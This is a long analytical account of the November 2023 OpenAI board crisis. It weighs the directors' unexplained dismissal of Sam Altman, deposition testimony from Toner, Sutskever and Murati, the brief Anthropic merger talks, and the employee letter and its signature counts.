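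By then secrecy was less useful to the directors. Once they had signed on Thursday 16 November, Altman had no vote, and three of the four would have had to agree to reverse the decision. They could have prepared an account of their reasons and briefed Nadella and the senior managers on Friday morning. That would have risked a leak, but saying nothing let Altman explain the dismissal to his own staff. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, and a man dismissed without being given examples would naturally call his colleagues. Still, the directors had no explanation as simple as the story of a coup.

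### An accusation without examples

The public explanation changed little during the crisis. On Friday the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" and that this had hindered its work. On Saturday, after several conversations with the board, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap wrote to staff that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He described it as a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. On Sunday night the directors stood by the decision in another statement, quoted in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

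| Date | Who explained | Reason given | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov 2023 | The board, in public | Altman was not consistently candid | None |
| 18 Nov 2023 | Lightcap, to staff | A breakdown in communication, no malfeasance | None |
| 19 Nov 2023 | The board | His behaviour and lack of transparency prevented supervision | None |
| Dec 2023 | Toner, in a newspaper interview | Loss of trust, not AI safety | None |
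| May 2024 | Toner, in a podcast interview | The directors could not believe what he told them | ChatGPT, the Startup Fund, safety processes, her paper |
| 2025 depositions | Toner and McCauley | A pattern of behaviour | At least six incidents |

Lightcap's short memo hurt the board. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour, but the memo described a breakdown in communication, which can be the fault of both sides. Read strictly, the memo is compatible with the later testimony, because the directors objected to what Altman told them about safety reviews and had not found that OpenAI's products were unsafe. But few employees could have drawn that distinction without knowing about the reviews. To most of them, "not malfeasance" must have sounded like an admission that Altman had done nothing very bad. The Sunday statement repeated the original charge more firmly but added no facts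 that employees could check.

The people whose support the board needed complained that it would not explain its decision. Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they would not get into why. Nadella told interviewers on 20 November that nobody on the board had told him about anything Altman had done wrong. Employees wrote in their letter that they had asked many times for specific facts and had never received written evidence. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and that it was not transparent about the firing, according to Robertson and colleagues.

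Murati's texts from that weekend complicate the complaint. She wrote to Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". The Verge dates this exchange to around 2:30 am on Monday. That cannot be Pacific time, because she also told him that the board wanted a new chief executive in place "tonight", and it had appointed Shear before midnight. So by late Sunday at the latest, the directors had explained their reasons at some length to at least one executive. This counts against the claim, in thezvi's reading of Hagey, that they never told even Murati why. It does not show that they told Nadella or the other executives, or that they offered anyone documents.

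Toner has given several reasons for her silence. In December 2023 she declined to discuss the incidents behind the firing, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*. OpenAI's internal investigation was still under way, and Toner had been advised to keep quiet. Six months after the dismissal she gave four examples on the TED AI Show and said she could not share them all. In 2025 she said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Helen Toner* that former directors remain under confidentiality obligations, that lawyers could compare her statements for small inconsistencies, and that a fuller account would involve people who had spoken to her in confidence. She added that there was no hidden secret and that what remained was "almost like boring detail".

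These reasons for silence apply better to 2025 than to November 2023. A former director cannot disclose the board's confidential information on her own authority, but in the days after the vote the four directors were the board and could have decided to publish it. The concern for people who had confided in them also applied then, but mainly to Murati, and most of McCauley's six incidents did not depend on her. The directors may have hesitated to publicise those incidents for other reasons. Publicising the test in India, for example, would have embarrassed Microsoft when the directors needed its cooperation.

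Toner also said on the podcast that Altman could always come up with an innocuous-sounding explanation for any individual case, which helps explain the silence. If the directors had published one incident, he would have answered it, and they might well have lost the argument over whether that incident alone justified a dismissal. But their silence also let people invent reasons for the dismissal. Reuters reported that November that researchers had written to the board about a breakthrough called Q*, and many readers took this to be the real cause. Toner told the Cognitive Revolution that the story was "totally false". The board knew about the research, which later led to OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, but received no such letter. She had not denied the story earlier because she did not want to disclose the company's unreleased work.

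### "Consistent with the mission"

Sutskever testified that the directors met the executive team on the weekend after Altman's removal. The executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". Employees, who had not been given an explanation for the removal, quoted the remark in their letter as something the board had told the leadership team.

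Toner does not deny the substance of Sutskever's account. As Robison summarises her version, she was answering an OpenAI lawyer who told her that the decision might bring down the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal obligations to the organisation) if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic. Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a reprint of the original Wall Street Journal interview, has a softer version in which the lawyer said that she *could* be in violation. Toner's and Sutskever's accounts are compatible if the lawyer attended the meeting he described, although she remembered responding to a legal threat to herself and he remembered a plea on behalf of the company.

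Toner's answer was defensible as a statement about OpenAI's purpose, because the business was only a means to the nonprofit's mission. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and help it instead, if that project came close to building AGI first. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would serve the mission. But for him the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no, and Toner has not described circumstances that weekend extreme enough that destroying the company would have served the mission.

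Her critics later accused her of contradicting herself, because she told the TED AI Show that the directors had not wanted the company to fall apart either. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, calls the accusation a misunderstanding, and he is right that there is no contradiction, because a director can want a company to survive without believing that the mission requires its survival. Toner also thought the executives were offering a false choice between the company's destruction and Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing.

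None of this would have helped an employee who heard the remark on Sunday or Monday. The executives had, in effect, asked what Altman had done to justify this much damage. Toner replied by addressing how much damage might be consistent with the mission, which alarmed people whose jobs were at stake.

### The talks with Anthropic

Sutskever also testified that the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. He placed this on Saturday 18 November or possibly Sunday, and was sure it was not Monday. He said Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call, and the board then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. They expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what these were, and the talks ended after what he called an extremely brief time.

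Sutskever recalled being "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He said that none of them opposed it and that Toner seemed the most supportive. When the transcript came out in 2025, Toner replied on social media that this part was false. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her as saying that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and reports that she disagreed with his recollection of the others' support.

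Toner's first denial answers a charge that Sutskever had not quite made. Marketing AI Institute's article says he identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Her second denial directly contradicts his testimony. He was describing other people's attitudes on a call two years earlier, and a director who merely wanted to hear the proposal could have seemed supportive to someone who hated it. Toner also had good reason to play down any enthusiasm. In questioning Sutskever, OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, had already linked Toner to her former employer Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky to his wife, Daniela Amodei. Eddy was plainly suggesting a conflict of interest, though she produced no evidence that one had influenced the vote. McCauley, D'Angelo or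 the Amodeis could resolve the disagreement, but no account from any of them has done so.

Whoever is right about the other directors, the merger talks separated Sutskever from them early. He had wanted a different chief executive for OpenAI, but within a day or two he was listening to a plan to put the company under a competitor's management. The majority also seems to have prepared few options, since directors with a permanent successor ready would hardly have needed to consider a merger on the first weekend.

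### How much weight the testimony can bear

Two years after the events, Sutskever often could not remember who had said what. The public has seen only parts of the three depositions. The published version of Sutskever's transcript omits pages 170 to 299, starting just after Musk's lawyer asks him why the board decided to reinstate Altman. Heath also describes the depositions unsealed in January 2026 as partial. Lawyers on each side chose which passages the jury would hear.

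Sutskever has by far the most money at stake. Heath puts his vested OpenAI shares at about $4 billion, based on a text in which Lightcap estimated that buying out employees would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's stake or $29 billion with it. Sutskever testified that his stake had grown since he left, but on his lawyer's instructions he refused to give a figure. He also said that during the crisis he had not worried about losing his equity. This claim cannot be tested from the transcript, though his continued criticism of Altman under oath suggests that money does not determine everything he says.

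Toner and McCauley had no equity, but the outcome damaged both their reputations, and a pattern of deceit by Altman is the best available justification for what they did. Toner's accounts from 2024 and 2026 agree closely, but this is weaker support than it appears because she has said she must keep her statements consistent in case lawyers compare them. People with different interests provide better support. Brockman confirmed that he had wanted D'Angelo and Toner off the board, and Sutskever, who has fallen out with Toner over the Anthropic talks, still agrees with her that Altman was dishonest. The evidence is therefore fairly strong on why the four directors distrusted Altman, but much weaker on who said what during the weekend.

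The directors disagree about the quality of the decision. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether the process had been correct, he answered that it was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". This answer was convenient for OpenAI and left out his own part. He was also a director, had been considering Altman's removal for longer than any of the others has admitted to, and had not checked his evidence with the people he named. Toner told the TED AI Show that the directors had talked it over "very intensively" for several weeks before deciding, and she has maintained that they wanted to strengthen OpenAI. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", a serious problem for a part-time board that depended on him for information.

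Both descriptions can be accurate because they apply to different parts of the directors' work. The directors spent weeks considering whether to remove Altman, but they seem to have spent very little time on what would happen the next day or on interviewing witnesses who might have strengthened their case. David Schizer, the law professor whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a nonprofit's directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that they should not tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from one. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. Even on that assumption, his opinion supports the directors' right to act but does not settle whether they could have explained themselves better.

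## Why Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever changed sides

Much of the independent directors' case against Altman came from two insiders, Murati and Sutskever. Murati supplied most of the screenshots, and Sutskever put them into the memo, argued for dismissal and signed the written consent. By early Monday, less than three days after the announcement, both had signed the letter asking the board to reinstate Altman and resign.

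Murati and Sutskever were reversing different positions. Murati had no vote, and by her own account she never wanted Altman to go. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he told Altman himself on the Friday video call. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine feature on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, Altman took the call in a Las Vegas hotel, where he was about to watch a Formula 1 race, and asked how he could help.

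Outsiders knew about Sutskever's part in the removal but not about Murati's. On Monday morning, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Sutskever and the board had thrown Altman out, and mentioned Murati only as the technology chief who had briefly taken over. Kevin Scott of Microsoft similarly wrote in a Sunday email to colleagues, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam". Murati could therefore change sides without retracting any public statement, while Sutskever had to disown an act publicly associated with him.

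### An interim chief executive who wanted her predecessor back

The four directors made Murati interim chief executive in the same document that removed Altman, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati failed to understand, "either willfully or not", that she had a pivotal part in making it legitimate.

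Murati was waiting for the directors to give reasons that the staff would accept, while they were waiting for an executive whom the staff trusted to vouch for those reasons. Toner has a point about Murati's influence, but the directors had spent weeks discussing the dismissal and could have settled this with her before they announced it. Murati had to face the staff with a one-sentence explanation that she had not written. According to Khaleej Times, she pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

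Murati also began texting Nadella on Friday 17 November, and she sent most of the messages in their exchange. That alone does not mean she had changed sides, since any new chief executive would contact the company's main partner, but by Sunday she clearly had. When the board issued a statement defending the dismissal, she apparently told Nadella that she was not putting her name on it. She had also "rehired" Altman. He asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew, and she said yes. An interim chief executive could presumably hire people, but only the board could give Altman his old job back. Even so, Murati was now using the authority the directors had given her to undo their decision.

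Murati also joined employees who were posting hearts on X to show that they wanted Altman back. Fortune (2023) lists her blue heart among the moments that kept the technology industry watching the site. Most employees would have taken it as a sign that she did not want to keep running OpenAI.

### Dating the "directionally very bad" texts

The fullest evidence of Murati's position is the 78 texts she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, reportedly from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. At around 2:30 am on Monday, Altman asked whether things were looking good or bad and told her that Nadella and others were anxious. She answered, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." When he asked to join the meeting, she told him the board did not want him there. She then wrote that the directors wanted a new chief executive, whom she called a "rando twitch guy", in place that night.

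She meant Shear, who had not yet been appointed, so the reported time cannot be Pacific. Comparing it with the other events of that night also shows which time zone it was probably in.

| If 2:30 am on Monday is in | Time in California | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific time | Monday, 2:30 am | No. The board had appointed Shear, and Nadella had already posted about hiring Altman |
| Eastern time | Sunday, 11:30 pm | No. The board had already appointed Shear |
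| UTC | Sunday, 6:30 pm | Yes. The appointment was a few hours away |

Only UTC works of the three, and software that extracts messages from phones often uses it. But the exhibits do not all seem to use the same time zone. Toner's Slack message announcing Shear to the staff is stamped 1:42 am on 20 November. If that is UTC, she sent it at 5:42 pm on Sunday, California time, before Murati told Altman that the board was still planning the appointment. If it is Eastern time, she sent it at 10:42 pm in California, which agrees with the other evidence for a late-evening announcement.

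If the texts are in UTC, the exchange ran from about Sunday morning to midnight in California. Altman and Brockman were negotiating at OpenAI's offices that day, which fits with Altman asking to come into a meeting.

The earlier time also rules out some explanations for Murati's switch. At 6:30 pm on Sunday, more than five hours before Nadella publicly welcomed Altman to Microsoft, she was already telling Altman what the board intended and hoping that Nadella could "help undo this". She was still interim chief executive, so she cannot have turned against the directors out of anger at losing the post. She probably turned against them first and lost the post afterwards. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says that the board replaced her with Shear as she moved quickly to bring Altman back.

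Altman was not sure of victory in these messages, which he sent two days before his return. He said he was "still willing to just walk away" if it would help, and worried that the directors were preparing lawsuits against him. He also asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If his account was accurate, at least some directors had encouraged him before they settled on Shear. That fits press reports that the board had agreed in principle on Saturday to resign. D'Angelo was still trying to get the other directors to accept some arrangement, but Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b".

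Murati had little hope of persuading the board. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter, she replied that it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's "hand on agi". She was writing to an ally in the middle of a crisis, and the directors might well have objected to her summary, but it fits Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. If Murati believed that the directors would accept losing the entire staff, she had good reason to look for help outside the company.

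Someone who distrusted Altman's honesty could easily be reluctant to let him control a powerful technology, so the phrase about AGI doesn't show that fear of advanced AI was the real reason for his dismissal.

Murati wrote to Altman that the directors had explained their reasons to her, as if the case had come from them. Much of it had started with her, but Altman could not have learned that from her message.

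### Murati's explanation and Toner's

Murati has since consistently said that she wanted Altman to manage better but did not want the board to dismiss him, and that after it did, she thought OpenAI might fall apart. The quarrel over GPT-4 Turbo suggests what she may have meant by calling her criticism "completely management related". Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that once Murati knew Altman's and Kwon's accounts did not match, she made sure the model went through the safety review anyway.

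Murati thought that what Altman had told her was untrue, but she had dealt with the immediate problem herself. A senior manager can do that many times, and complain about having to, without concluding that the company would be better off under someone else. She might reasonably have hoped that the directors would warn Altman or supervise him more closely.

Sutskever recalled that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman, which counts against this explanation. So does Toner's account that two executives told the directors there was no point in giving Altman feedback. Toner did not say which executive made which remark, so Sutskever may have made the harsher ones. Still, the directors had heard Murati's complaints in private and had some reason to think she would at least accept the dismissal.

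In trial testimony, Toner explained Murati's behaviour by saying that she was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after Altman's removal.

Toner's line shows how much influence an interim chief executive had that weekend, but "passive" is hard to reconcile with the texts. By Sunday evening Murati had rehired Altman, refused to back the board's statement and asked the head of Microsoft for help. Toner may have been thinking of Friday and Saturday, when Murati could still have sided with either the board or Altman. Or she may have meant that Murati did nothing for the directors, which is true. Toner also has an interest in emphasizing Murati's hesitation, because it makes the directors' poor preparation seem less responsible for the outcome.

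It was not obvious on Sunday evening which side would win. Murati herself reported that the directors were firm and about to appoint someone else. If she had only wanted to be on the winning side, she might have waited a few more hours. But she worked every day with people who wanted Altman back, and she may have judged that the directors would eventually lose even if they won that night.

Murati may also have signed the employee letter first to protect herself, since she would have been in a difficult position if Altman returned and learned that she had supplied the screenshots. Nobody has produced a message in which she says this. The suspicion rests on what she had to lose and on Toner's testimony that she did not want to tell her team about her part in the dismissal.

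Murati's messages on Monday are better evidence for her stated motive. She asked Nadella to make a public statement soon in support of "the joint [OpenAI] team", because it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had founded xAI that year). Nadella had by then announced that Altman was coming to Microsoft, and she wanted to keep the researchers together, whichever company employed them. Nadella wanted the same thing, so she may have chosen her words to suit him. But she wrote them during the crisis, long before anyone questioned her under oath.

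In June 2026 Murati went further than she had in her deposition. According to 凤凰网科技, she told a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. She said the weekend looked chaotic from outside, but that she had known at every point that she needed to provide stability and get the team working again. Her account is tidier than the texts suggest, and it leaves out her part in the events that made the rescue necessary. It agrees with the texts on the main point, that she was trying to reverse the decision from an early stage.

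Murati has never claimed that she came to trust Altman. According to Robertson and colleagues, she testified that after his return he was still slow to make decisions, sometimes avoided controversial ones, and told people what they wanted to hear. She had written down similar complaints in September 2022. Her opinion of him seems to have stayed much the same throughout, even though she wanted the board to know about his faults in October 2023 and wanted him back in charge in November.

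### The other managers and the first resignations

Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, joined Murati in pressing the board to resign. Both men knew something about the accusations. Kwon was the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and Lightcap was the source, through Murati, of the claim in Sutskever's memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out.

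The directors might have expected such people to support them or at least stay neutral, but a manager could believe Altman had misquoted Kwon and still think it was reckless to dismiss him without warning. Sutskever's account of the executives' weekend meeting with the directors supports this reading, because he described the executives as defending the company's survival, not Altman's honesty.

Lightcap and Kwon also had to keep the company running while dealing with customers, contracts and several hundred frightened employees. They were no better able than Murati to explain what Altman had done. Lightcap had told the staff on Saturday that there was no malfeasance, so he could hardly have defended the dismissal as necessary unless the directors gave him a new reason.

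On Friday night, news came out that three of the first researchers to leave were going, without waiting for the managers: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team assessing the dangers of advanced models; and Szymon Sidor, a long-serving researcher. No letter was circulating yet, and Microsoft had not publicly offered anyone a job.

Pachocki's departure was especially awkward for the board because he opposed Altman's removal even though the directors might have seen him as a victim of Altman's conduct. According to Sutskever's memo, Altman had misled Pachocki and others, yet Pachocki left within hours of the dismissal. He may not have known about the accusation, or he may have thought he had benefited from Altman's indecision, since he had risen while Sutskever's position weakened.

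Madry, the head of a safety team, was among the first to resign. His resignation suggested that researchers concerned with safety might not side with the nonprofit's directors.

### Sutskever's post and signature

Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal. The resignations on Friday night were the first clear sign that he was wrong, but he took no public action for two more days. During that time he heard the executives' warning, listened to the proposal for a merger with Anthropic and remained on the board that appointed Shear.

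At 5:15 am on Monday, Sutskever posted on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He did not withdraw any accusation or mention Altman. Many readers took the post as an admission that the dismissal had been unjustified, but its wording is equally consistent with him believing that the board had good reasons for a decision that turned out disastrously.

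Sutskever also signed the employee letter, which called for every director, including him, to resign. Early on Monday morning, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" She answered, "It seems so. Ilya [Sutskever] signed our petition."

This exchange probably did take place in the early hours in California, because before midnight there, the board on which Sutskever sat had only just appointed Shear, and Nadella had not yet announced the new Microsoft team that the letter's signatories threatened to join. Scott had evidently heard similar predictions before, perhaps on Saturday, when the directors were reportedly ready to step down. Murati was again too optimistic, as the three independent directors could still act without Sutskever and held out for almost 41 hours after his post.

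Her word "our" also shows that Murati already regarded the effort Sutskever was joining as her own. The two had collected evidence against Altman together only weeks earlier. Now both were on his side, though Murati had switched first.

Sutskever testified at the trial on 11 May 2026 about why he had supported Altman's return, which the published part of his 2025 deposition ends too early to cover. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as saying that he felt he had put his life into OpenAI, "and I didn't want it to be destroyed".

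Sutskever stood by his reasons for removing Altman. He said an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" is not conducive to reaching "any grand goal". But he regretted how the board had carried out the removal. He again said the board had been rushed and inexperienced, and added that it had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". If that advice was to say as little as possible, he shared the employees' grievance, although he was one of the four directors who could have ignored the advice.

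### Friendship, the merger and money

Friendship may also have played a part in Sutskever's switch. According to WIRED, Brockman said that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" until the dismissal. The Wall Street Journal reported during the crisis that Brockman's wife, Anna, had wept at OpenAI's offices as she pleaded with Sutskever to change his mind. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding there in 2019.

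The appeal could easily have affected Sutskever. He had treated the dismissal as a question of how the company should be run, and now a friend was in tears over what he had done. This may explain the tone of his post, which reads more like an apology than a change of policy. But he had already been willing to write a critical memo about Brockman, so friendship had not stopped him before. If he hoped changing sides would restore the friendship, it did not work. OpenAI's lawyer said at the trial that he had remained estranged from Brockman and Altman, despite attempts to repair the relationship.

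Sutskever's dislike of the proposed merger with Anthropic explains the timing less well, because by his own account the talks were over before Monday. The talks probably did weaken his trust in the other directors. When the executives warned that the company might not survive, he could no longer assume that those directors would do everything possible to save it.

Money is the hardest motive to assess. Sutskever revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, a little under 1% of a business then valued at about $850 billion. OpenAI was worth far less in November 2023, so the figure of about $4 billion based on Lightcap's text is a better guide to what he stood to lose at the time. Either sum would be enough to influence almost anyone. Musk's lawyers wanted to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused, but gave both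 sides extra leeway in questioning him because of his "unique position".

Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his equity, but he was speaking only about the Saturday after the dismissal. By Monday, many more employees had threatened to leave, so his testimony, even if true, does not establish what he was thinking when he signed the employee letter.

Money was probably not Sutskever's main concern when he changed sides. He had turned down an offer of $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI at the start, and he continued to criticize Altman. Neither fact proves that he ignored the money. His vote to remove Altman does not show that he was unconcerned about his shares, because he did not expect the staff to react strongly and so had no reason to think he would lose anything by it.

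By Monday morning all these motives favoured the same choice. If OpenAI collapsed, Sutskever would lose the project he had spent eight years on, his friends would lose theirs, and his shares would be worth little or nothing. Even he may not be able to say which of these mattered most. The change in his expectations is easier to date. When he signed the written consent on Thursday, he did not foresee that the company itself would be at risk, so none of these considerations stopped him. By Monday he had seen senior researchers resign, the executives oppose the board and much of the staff prepare to leave for Microsoft.

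Murati and Sutskever seem to have changed sides because they had concluded that OpenAI would not survive the attempt to remove Altman, not because of new evidence about him. Murati still thought he misled people, and Sutskever still thought that was a good reason to remove him. Employees could not tell this from the letter. They saw the signatures of the chief scientist who had dismissed Altman and the executive appointed to replace him, and could reasonably conclude that the case against him had collapsed.

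Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Murati later the same year, and each started a competing company. This suggests that neither had decided the original complaints about Altman were mistaken, though they may have left for other reasons, including the chance to run their own companies.

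## The employee letter and what its signatures show

By the end of Monday 20 November, about 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed the letter, including Murati and Sutskever. The letter was a complaint about the board's conduct and a conditional threat to leave, which is more specific than a vote of confidence in Altman.

### What the employees signed

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter in full. The signatories wrote that "the process" by which the directors removed Altman and Brockman had jeopardised their work, and that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI". They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith, never providing written evidence, replacing Murati within two days, and telling executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

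Nearly all of these complaints concern meetings between the directors and OpenAI's senior managers. Most of the signatories had not attended, so they were trusting the managers' account of what the directors had said. The signatories did not claim that Altman had been honest with the board. Few of them could have known whether he had, and leaving out the claim allowed Murati to sign without contradicting what she had told the directors in October.

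The employees demanded that all four current directors resign after appointing two new "lead independent directors", "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a former Salesforce executive, and Hurd had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. The two new directors would have made up the whole board unless Altman and Brockman also regained their seats. The letter's word "reinstates" could have meant only their jobs or their board seats too. If it included their seats, Altman and Brockman would have held half the votes on the board that supervised them.

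The threat was loosely worded. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, then that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. They set no deadline, and nobody resigned by signing. They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees. The staff had reason to believe that promise on Monday morning, whether or not Microsoft could have kept it.

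### Who wrote and circulated it

The published text of the letter was finished overnight. It mentions the Microsoft subsidiary, which Nadella announced at 11:53 pm on Sunday, and VentureBeat reports that news of the letter broke before 6 am on Monday, with about 500 signatures. Unless some names came from an earlier version, employees signed at an average rate of more than 80 an hour.

The letter probably had an earlier version. Altman had asked Murati by text whether to send the directors the employees' letter, and their exchange seems to have ended at around midnight, minutes after Nadella's announcement. If Altman meant a draft of the same letter, its organisers had begun before Microsoft had made public job offers. They may have been thinking of joining a different company. According to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the notes to a podcast interview, Altman's group had been designing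 a backup company called "Phoenix" at his house since Saturday morning.

Altman's question also shows that he knew about the letter and expected some say in when the directors saw it. Murati called it "our petition", and *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* identifies her as the first signatory. VentureBeat reports that twelve high-ranking employees signed the letter and about 500 others supported it. The senior managers were plainly among its organisers, though none of these accounts names the person who drafted it.

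In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the petition. She did not name the firm or her source, so the report needs confirmation, but she published it while people were still signing.

None of this means that the managers invented the anger. Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* summarises Brockman's later account, in which employees streamed out of the office, cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and packed into colleagues' backyards to hear speeches about what to do next. He said that so many people tried to sign the letter that Google Docs briefly crashed. Brockman wanted his job back and remembers the weekend fondly, which may colour his account. But a dozen executives could not have found 500 people willing to sign overnight unless those people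 were already awake and talking to one another.

### Why the totals differ

Reported signature counts differ because journalists took them from a letter that kept changing. The published copy that Silicon Republic (2023) saw had 599 names, and *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600 from a copy that ABC News had obtained. By early afternoon, *700 of OpenAI's 770 Employees Threaten to Quit* (Quinn, 2023) cited a New York Times figure of more than 700. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported over 737. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023) gave the highest figure with a time attached. A day later, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still used a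 lower one.

| Pacific time | Signatures | Total staff given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 20 Nov, before 6 am | 505 | 700 or 770 | VentureBeat |
| Mon, hour unknown | Nearly 500 | Over 700 | Neowin |
| Mon, by 8:39 am | Over 500 | About 700 | Shontell |
| Hour unknown | 599 | Not given | Silicon Republic |
| Mon, hour unknown | Nearly 600 | Not given | Zahn |
| Mon, by 12:41 pm | More than 700 | 770 | Quinn |
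| Hour unknown | Over 737 | 770 | Maginative |
| Mon, end of day | 747 | 770 | The Irish Times |
| Tue 21 Nov | At least 725 | About 770 | Good Morning America |

Reports differ on the size of the workforce as well as the number of signatures. The first 505 signatures represented 72% of a staff of 700 but 66% of 770, and VentureBeat uses both totals in the same article. The 770 figure became standard later on Monday. Accounts put the final number of signatures at 738 or 745, and The Verge's article on Murati says more than 750. No audited list exists, so "about 745 of 770", or 97%, is as precise as the evidence allows.

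These differences matter little after Monday lunchtime, since every later count is above 90%. They matter more for the early morning, because about a third of the staff had not yet signed when the letter became news. Those people made their decision knowing that most of their colleagues, including Sutskever, had signed.

### Why people signed

Employees who signed the letter could have had very different reasons for doing so, and some gave theirs in public. Chelsea Voss, who worked at OpenAI, defended Altman and Brockman on X the next day. Voss (2023) wrote that she felt "safe expressing myself to leadership", urged the board to consider what the company had created for millions of people, and said she chose "to continue building with these excellent leaders". She was expressing straightforward loyalty to two men she had worked for. She was also writing under her own name while their return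 was still uncertain, when an employee with doubts would have been least likely to post them.

Anger at the process has wider support, because even some people who refused to sign felt it. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that by Monday morning he thought the board should probably resign because it had lost too much credibility and trust with employees. Jan Leike, who led that team with Sutskever, also did not sign, but he posted that the board should resign.

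Fear for the company must have fed many employees' anger, and the two are hard to separate. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that several staff members posted the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" early on Monday. The line can be read as a threat, but also as a description of what they were about to lose. Sutskever later cited the same fear for the company under oath. Maginative reports that on Sunday night he had told staff Altman would definitely not return as chief executive. When the letter circulated, employees who wanted the old company back therefore had no obvious way to get it other than signing.

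Immigration status gave some employees a further reason to worry, because someone on a US work visa who loses a job usually has about 60 days to find another sponsor. Fortune (2023) reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to staff whose visa status the upheaval might affect. His offer shows what a competitor thought would appeal to these employees, but it is not evidence that any particular person signed the letter because of visa concerns. Resigning without another job would have been unusually risky for visa holders, so the letter's line about Microsoft jobs probably mattered more to them than the rest of it.

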